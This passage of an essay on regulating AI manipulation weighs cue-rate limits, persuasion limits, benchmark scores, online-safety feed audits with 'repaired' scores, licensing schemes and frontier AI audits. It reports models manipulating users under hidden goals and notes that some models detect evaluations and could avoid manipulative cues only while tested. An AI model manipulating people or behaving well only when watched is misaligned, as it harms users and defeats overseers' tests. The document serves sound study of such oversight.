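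Replies from the same conversation aren't independent, so the sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If the 300 replies come from 60 conversations and the cues are concentrated in a few of them, finding none in the sample shows only that fewer than about 5 percent of conversations contain any cues.

A model slightly over the limit can also pass by chance. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and the model's true rate is 11.5 percent. In a sample of 300 replies, the model has almost a one-in-four chance of passing. If the developer can run the test three times and report the best result, the chance is better than even. A usable rule would have to fix the sample size in advance and require developers to report every attempt.

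To avoid reading thousands of replies by hand, the DeepMind team used an AI judge, a language model that decides whether each reply contains each cue. On clear examples labeled by experts, 92.8 percent of the replies it flagged contained the cue, and it flagged 93.8 percent of the replies that contained the cue. On a second set full of borderline cases, it matched ordinary people's labels only 57.3 percent of the time.

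That second result is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and people disagreed about them too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.15 between experts and the AI judge and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. These cases would matter most in a legal dispute, since a company just above the limit would challenge every doubtful one.

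Errors are an even bigger problem for a strict limit. If the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of clean replies, a model that never uses a cue will fail a 1 percent limit. In simulated conversations where the model's only instruction was to help someone decide, the judge flagged 1.9 percent of replies, and the study doesn't report how many of those flags were mistakes.

### Limiting the effect on beliefs

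A legislature could ignore a model's wording and limit how far the model moves people's opinions. This would catch manipulation that a list of cues would miss, but it could also restrict persuasion by good arguments. DeepMind's measure has the same problem, and its researchers call it "persuasive efficacy" because it counts changes of mind whether or not manipulation caused them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what a limit would cover. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They then rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

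They also compared instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on average, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values moved opinions less than using facts, and some of the psychological strategies moved them less than the simple instruction. A limit of 9 points would therefore have allowed the simple instruction but ruled out the one that asked for evidence.

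A defender of the limit could reply that much of this evidence was false, and would be partly right. When instructed to concentrate on facts, one version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate only 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Another kind of training raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points without a significant change in persuasion. The number of factual claims a model made mattered most, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model that made the same number of claims, all of them true, would probably persuade people about as much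 and exceed the same limit.

More recent experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) support the same conclusion. They compared AI models with ordinary people, fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching that included practice against the AI, while the AI moved them by about 14 points. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making things up.

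A legislator might forbid AI models to be more persuasive than the best human debaters. In the same study, the AI did no better than the coached debaters when it had to write replies of about 55 words instead of 294 and wait as long as a human would. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants felt they had learned less. So a company could comply by giving people less information, even though the limit is meant to protect their ability to make an informed decision.

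The measured effect also depends on when researchers ask. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points when researchers asked participants again five to ten months later. A 5-point limit would therefore be very strict if the effect were measured on the day of the conversation, but would restrict almost nothing if it were measured a year later. A developer could also get a lower figure by testing its model on people who already agree with the position the model argues for, since their views can't shift much further toward it.

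The size of an effect also does not show whether it is harmful. In another of the 2026 experiments, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. A limit on influence would treat the AI's effect the same as an equal increase in donations to a fraud.

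### Using a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or simulated conversations with a method of scoring the answers. Running one is much cheaper than recruiting ten thousand people, so a developer could test every new version of a model. Akbulut and colleagues mention several benchmarks for manipulation or deception, such as DarkBench, which tests for flattery and tricks that keep users talking. A safe harbor could protect any model that scores above some minimum.

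The main weakness of a benchmark is that no real person takes part, so it can't show whether anyone was misled. Simulating people also affects how the model behaves. When the DeepMind team replaced participants with a language model simulating them, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent when the tested model had explicit instructions, and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent when it had only a hidden goal. The researchers think this is because simulated participants interact differently. Under a 15 percent limit, the model with only a hidden goal would pass with real people and fail with simulated ones.

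A high score on another quality, such as factual accuracy, can also be misleading. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), three legal scholars argue that pushing models to score well on accuracy can increase people's blind trust in them and hide subtler kinds of influence. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens. A chatbot could, for example, list five true advantages of a pension product, leave out the early withdrawal fee, and still get a perfect score for accuracy.

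A model might also detect a manipulation test and avoid the cues only while the test lasts, so a good score is harder to interpret. Some models have generated text during evaluations saying that they were probably being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a language model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

A manipulation benchmark would be harder to game if its questions were kept secret and changed often, and if it tested models in conversations that closely resemble real use. Some scores are also harder to game than others, as audits of online safety show. A benchmark would be more convincing if its scores predicted what happened to real users, but the DeepMind results suggest that this will be hard to achieve with cue counts.

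### False claims and hidden goals

A narrower rule could ban particular acts instead of limiting a rate. A company knows whether its offer ends tonight and how many washing machines it has in stock, so an inspector could compare the chatbot's statements with the company's records. EU consumer law, which continues to apply alongside the AI Act, already forbids traders from falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. A similar rule for chatbots outside sales would be a sure shipwreck, making the false claim unlawful however many people believed it and leaving everything else to Article 5. It would be much less useful for appeals to guilt or fear, because an inspector would have no record to check them against.

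A regulator could also look at what a company tells its chatbot to do. The two versions of the model in the DeepMind study differed in their instructions, which take minutes to read. A ban on instructions to use manipulative cues would fit the word "purposefully" in Article 5 and wouldn't depend on an AI judge. But companies could respond by giving the model a goal and letting it choose the method, which worked about as well in the policy experiments.

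To deal with that, the rule would have to cover the hidden goal itself, for example by requiring an investment chatbot to tell customers that the company earns a commission on one of the funds. Akbulut and colleagues kept the goal hidden in both versions, so their results can't show how much disclosure would help. Research on disclosing the use of AI is discouraging. Krook cites evidence that telling people they are talking to an AI can deepen their trust in it, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that labeling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive. But unlike an AI label, disclosing a commission gives customers a specific reason to doubt the advice. Researchers could test this by repeating the finance experiment and disclosing the goal to half of the participants.

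## Online-safety audits: when a passing score limits the harm

A social media feed is easier to audit than a conversation with a chatbot, because the platform picks from existing posts and an auditor can count which ones it shows. Regulators in the UK and the EU want platforms to measure how well they protect children from harmful posts. Two researchers at the University of Bath have worked out when a low score on such a measure guarantees that a feed contains little harm, even if the platform chooses posts to lower its score. Debt-to-income ratios and laboratory emissions figures came with no such guarantee.

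### What regulators ask platforms to measure

In the UK, the child-safety duties in the Online Safety Act have been in force since July 2025, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces them. A platform that takes the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as complying, but platforms may protect children in other ways instead, so the codes work as a safe harbor. The codes mostly list steps, such as default settings that stop strangers from contacting children, so this safe harbor isn't quantitative.

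Ofcom proposed further measures in June 2025. One proposal was that platforms collect safety metrics while testing their recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees, according to Burnat and Davidson's *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026). The proposal, as they describe it, sets no value that the metrics must reach. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) is one of the decisions that followed the consultation.

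The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) recommend that platforms regularly test their recommender systems and choose metrics to track whether their measures work. The passages on testing and metrics set no required score. The Commission calls the guidelines voluntary and will use them as a benchmark when it judges compliance, but following all of them "shall not automatically entail compliance." They therefore give platforms less certainty than a safe harbor would.

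Mondaq's *Evaluating online safety measures* describes an Ofcom discussion paper that sorts metrics into process, risk and harm. For a feed, a process metric might be the number of posts that moderators review, a risk metric might be the share of recommendations that software flags as harmful, and a harm metric might be the share of children who say they saw something harmful.

Surveys of children suggest that little has changed in the UK since the duties took effect. Ofcom (2026) reported in May that 73 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds had seen harmful content within a four-week period, and about a third of those children remembered seeing it while scrolling their feed. TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. In July, Ofcom was investigating whether TikTok does enough to protect children (Tate, 2026).

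A platform can't change survey answers by relabeling its posts. But surveys rely on children's memories and can't test a new design before launch. Regulators will probably also need scores from software, even though platforms can influence those scores.

### How a score can improve while the harm stays the same

Suppose a platform can show a video promoting starvation diets with either of two captions. A software detector that scores posts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) gives the video 0.9 with the first caption and 0.1 with the second. If the platform switches every child from the first version to the second, the average score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but the children still see the same video. Platforms make similar choices whenever they pick a thumbnail, a translation, an automatic summary or one of several near-identical posts. Goodhart's law suggests that once regulators reward a low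 score, platforms will make these choices with the score in mind.

Burnat and Davidson model an audit with five steps:

1. The auditor publishes a list of changes that might leave a post's meaning intact, such as a new caption or a paraphrase.
2. Reviewers judge which versions really mean the same thing, and the auditor groups those versions into a class.
3. The detector scores every version.
4. The platform decides what share of its recommendations each version gets. The auditor multiplies each score by that share and adds up the results, which gives the average score.
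5. The platform passes if the average is no higher than a published limit.

One of their sample classes comes from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, and contains four sentences that express hatred of women with different verbs.

If two versions in a class have different scores, the platform can lower its average by switching to the lower-scoring one. To prevent this, Burnat and Davidson give every version the highest score of any version in its class. Both versions of the diet video then score 0.9, so the platform can lower its average only by showing the video less often.

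Giving every version the average score of its class would also make switching pointless. But the diet video would then score 0.5, even though the detector had rated one version as clearly harmful. Burnat and Davidson prove that the class's highest score is the lowest an auditor can assign if every version must get the same score and no version's score may go down.

### Why the repaired score limits harm

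With the repaired scores, the following bound holds for every mix of posts the platform could choose:

H* ≤ M/α + η

- **H\*** is the share of recommendations that are actually harmful, from 0 to 1.
- **M** is the average repaired score across all recommendations.
- **α** (alpha) measures how well the detector recognizes harmful content. The auditor finds the highest score in each class labeled harmful, and α is the lowest of these.
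- **η** (eta) is an upper limit on the share of recommendations that could go to versions whose true harmfulness differs from their class's label.

Suppose all the labels are correct, so η is 0, and α is 0.85. Every harmful recommendation then has a repaired score of at least 0.85. If 30 percent of the feed were harmful, the average score would be at least 0.30 × 0.85, or 0.255. A feed with an average of 0.20 therefore can't be more than 0.20/0.85, or about 23.5 percent, harmful. If some labels may be wrong, the auditor adds to this limit the share of the feed that those errors could affect.

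Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with a made-up catalog of four harmless posts and three harmful ones. Each harmful post has an original version and an altered version that the detector mostly misses. The last column gives how much the platform gains from showing each version, for example in viewing time.

| Version | Ordinary score | Repaired score | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
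| Harmless 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Harmless 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Harmless 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Harmful A, original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Harmful A, altered | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Harmful B, original | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Harmful B, altered | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Harmful C, original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Harmful C, altered | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The platform chooses the most valuable mix that passes. The next table shows how much of that mix is harmful at three different limits.

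| Audit limit | Harmful share, ordinary score | Harmful share, repaired score | Guaranteed ceiling, repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 percent | 0 | 11.8 percent |
| 0.15 | 100 percent | 1.2 percent | 17.6 percent |
| 0.20 | 100 percent | 7.4 percent | 23.5 percent |

At a limit of 0.10, the ordinary score lets the platform fill its whole feed with the altered version of B. With the repaired score, the platform does best by showing only Harmless 3. At 0.20, it shows the altered version of A 7.4 percent of the time and Harmless 4 the rest of the time.

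The zero at 0.10 isn't guaranteed, because it depends on what is most valuable to this platform. A platform with other priorities could combine Harmless 1 with 6.25 percent of B and still pass. At 0.20, the most harmful mix that passes contains 18.75 percent of B. That is below the 23.5 percent ceiling because the harmless post's own score uses up part of the limit.

Keeping the ordinary score and lowering the limit works badly here. At a limit of 0.06, the altered version of B could still fill 20 percent of the feed, while a feed showing only Harmless 2 would fail.

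With the repaired score and a limit of 0.20, the value of the platform's best feed falls from 0.82 to 0.672. If the auditor used class averages instead, the value would be slightly higher, at 0.683, but 14.6 percent of the feed would be harmful.

Burnat and Davidson also generated 500 random catalogs and used a limit of 0.20. On average, the most valuable feed was 100 percent harmful with the ordinary score and 11.6 percent with the repaired one. The catalogs' design favored a large gap, because every harmful post had a low-scoring and slightly more valuable version. In another test, they took the classes from HateCheck but still made up the scores and values. The harmful share was 47.2 percent with the ordinary score and 17.2 percent with the repaired one.

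### What the guarantee depends on

None of these tests used data from a real platform, so nobody knows how large α and η would be in practice. The guarantee is very sensitive to α. If the detector gives every version of one harmful post a score of 0.05, α falls to 0.05, and a limit of 0.20 gives a ceiling of 400 percent, which guarantees nothing. Burnat and Davidson would report such a class separately as uncertified until the detector improves, which is honest but leaves the content the detector handles worst outside the guarantee.

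The grouping matters just as much. If the auditor groups versions too loosely, a chain of small changes can put a harmful post and a harmless one in the same class. If the grouping is too strict, an altered version can end up in its own class and keep its low score. In one of Burnat and Davidson's examples, a stricter grouping standard lowered α from 0.85 to 0.10. At a limit of 0.20, that would raise the ceiling from 23.5 percent to 200 percent.

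A platform can exploit a single wrong label. If one harmful version in 1,000 is labeled harmless, the platform could fill its entire feed with that version. An average accuracy of 99.9 percent does not prevent this, so the auditor needs a limit on the error for each version. With α at 0.90 and an error limit of 18 percent per version, passing at 0.20 guarantees only that the expected harmful share is at most about 40 percent.

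Burnat and Davidson suggest at least three reviewers per version, and estimate that checking a class of 20 versions would take about an hour of work. But three matching labels are weak evidence, because at the usual 95 percent confidence level they are compatible with an error rate as high as 63 percent. Lowering that bound below 5 percent takes 59 matching labels per version, or about 20 hours of work for the class. An auditor could instead treat the majority's label as correct, but then the guarantee would depend on that assumption.

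The bound also assumes that the rules of the audit stay fixed. It doesn't cover new kinds of alteration, harmful posts missing from the auditor's catalog, errors from checking only a sample of recommendations, or platforms that lobby for a weaker audit. Because the bound limits the average across the children in the audit, a feed that is 7 percent harmful overall could be 70 percent harmful for one child in ten. A regulator could reduce that problem by auditing vulnerable groups separately.

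### What chatbots would need

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a larger share of children than adults use chatbots. The EU guidelines set design requirements, but no numerical limit, for chatbots that are part of a platform. Platforms should assess the risks first, warn minors that the answers can be wrong, and never use the chatbot to push them toward purchases.

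To apply Burnat and Davidson's method, an auditor would first have to decide which replies to group into the same class. Two replies can give the same advice while only one makes the user feel guilty, so the classes would have to separate replies by manipulative technique as well as by meaning. They would also have to account for the conversation, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on it, as with the weight-loss advice to a user with an eating disorder.

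A chatbot also writes new replies constantly, so the auditor can't list every version in advance. One option would be to sample real conversations, have another model reword each reply in many ways, and use the highest score among the rewordings. If the auditor missed the highest-scoring version, the repaired score would be too low and the guarantee could fail.

More rewordings make that less likely, but they also produce more false alarms. If its errors are independent, an AI judge that wrongly flags 2 percent of clean replies has about a 33 percent chance of flagging at least one of 20 clean versions. A chatbot that never manipulated anyone would have a repaired cue rate of about 33 percent. In practice the errors would probably overlap, which would lower this figure, but the method still needs a more accurate judge than an ordinary count of cues does.

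### Which requirements can sort good firms from bad

Even with a good measure, a regulator may not be able to admit every firm that meets a requirement and keep out all the others. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a regulator that can see only a model's performance on test data. In the proposed scheme, a company pays a fee to enter the market and picks a license, which sets the most it can charge depending on the test results. Ideally, companies that fail the requirement would expect to lose money and stay out, while those that meet it could expect a profit.

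They prove that such licenses exist only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. (The set of failing results must also include its own boundary. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions with both properties a credal set.)

The four-fifths rule for hiring shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose tool A passes 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, and tool B does the reverse. Both fail the rule because the lower pass rate is only 0.67 of the higher. If an employer assigns each applicant to one of the tools at random, with equal probability, 50 percent of men and 50 percent of women pass, so the ratio is 1 and the mixture meets the rule. Suppose also that the entry fee is $1 million, and that under some license the expected earnings are $900,000 for A and $800,000 for B. The mixture's expected earnings are $850,000, because half its results come from each tool.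 The same averaging applies under every license, so any set of licenses that keeps out both tools also keeps out the compliant mixture.

Mixing two models that each fall short of a 90 percent minimum for average accuracy can't produce one that meets it. Checklists, however, often let a mixture of failing models pass. For example, if one model fails only on safety and another only on accuracy, a mixture of the two may pass both tests. The regulator could exclude all mixtures of failing models, but would then turn away some firms that meet the requirements.

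The average repaired score for a feed satisfies Singh and colleagues' condition if a score exactly at the limit counts as a failure. But so does the ordinary average, even though an entirely harmful feed can pass under it. Their theorem is about whether firms sort themselves correctly under a requirement, so the regulator still has to make sure the requirement measures the right thing. The theorem also assumes that firms know how well their models perform and respond to expected profits. Price caps that depend on test results would be a big change from the AI laws described earlier.

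### Independent auditors

Only the platform has complete records of how often it shows each version of a post, so an outside auditor needs access to those records. In May 2026 Ofcom was exploring whether to use its powers to require independent audits and to watch platforms' algorithms and moderation systems at work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar access to the leading AI developers. Auditors would examine confidential material such as model internals, training processes and company records, and would interview staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1, the best current practice, still relies heavily on information from the company. The most advanced developers should soon reach level 2, where auditors see more confidential information and depend less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, but at level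 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

New York's hiring audits show why access alone isn't enough, since auditors have wide discretion and employers choose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major model update.

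They also want to protect audit criteria against gaming. Keeping the tests secret would help, but then a company couldn't check in advance whether it would pass. The repaired score prevents one kind of gaming without secrecy, because even a platform that knows every detail of the audit gains nothing by switching between versions in the same class.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbor that would protect auditors and safety researchers rather than developers. People who test AI systems in good faith would get legal protection, and auditors would have to follow established best practices to keep it. This would make it less risky to look for and report dangerous flaws, while leaving developers liable for the harm those flaws cause.
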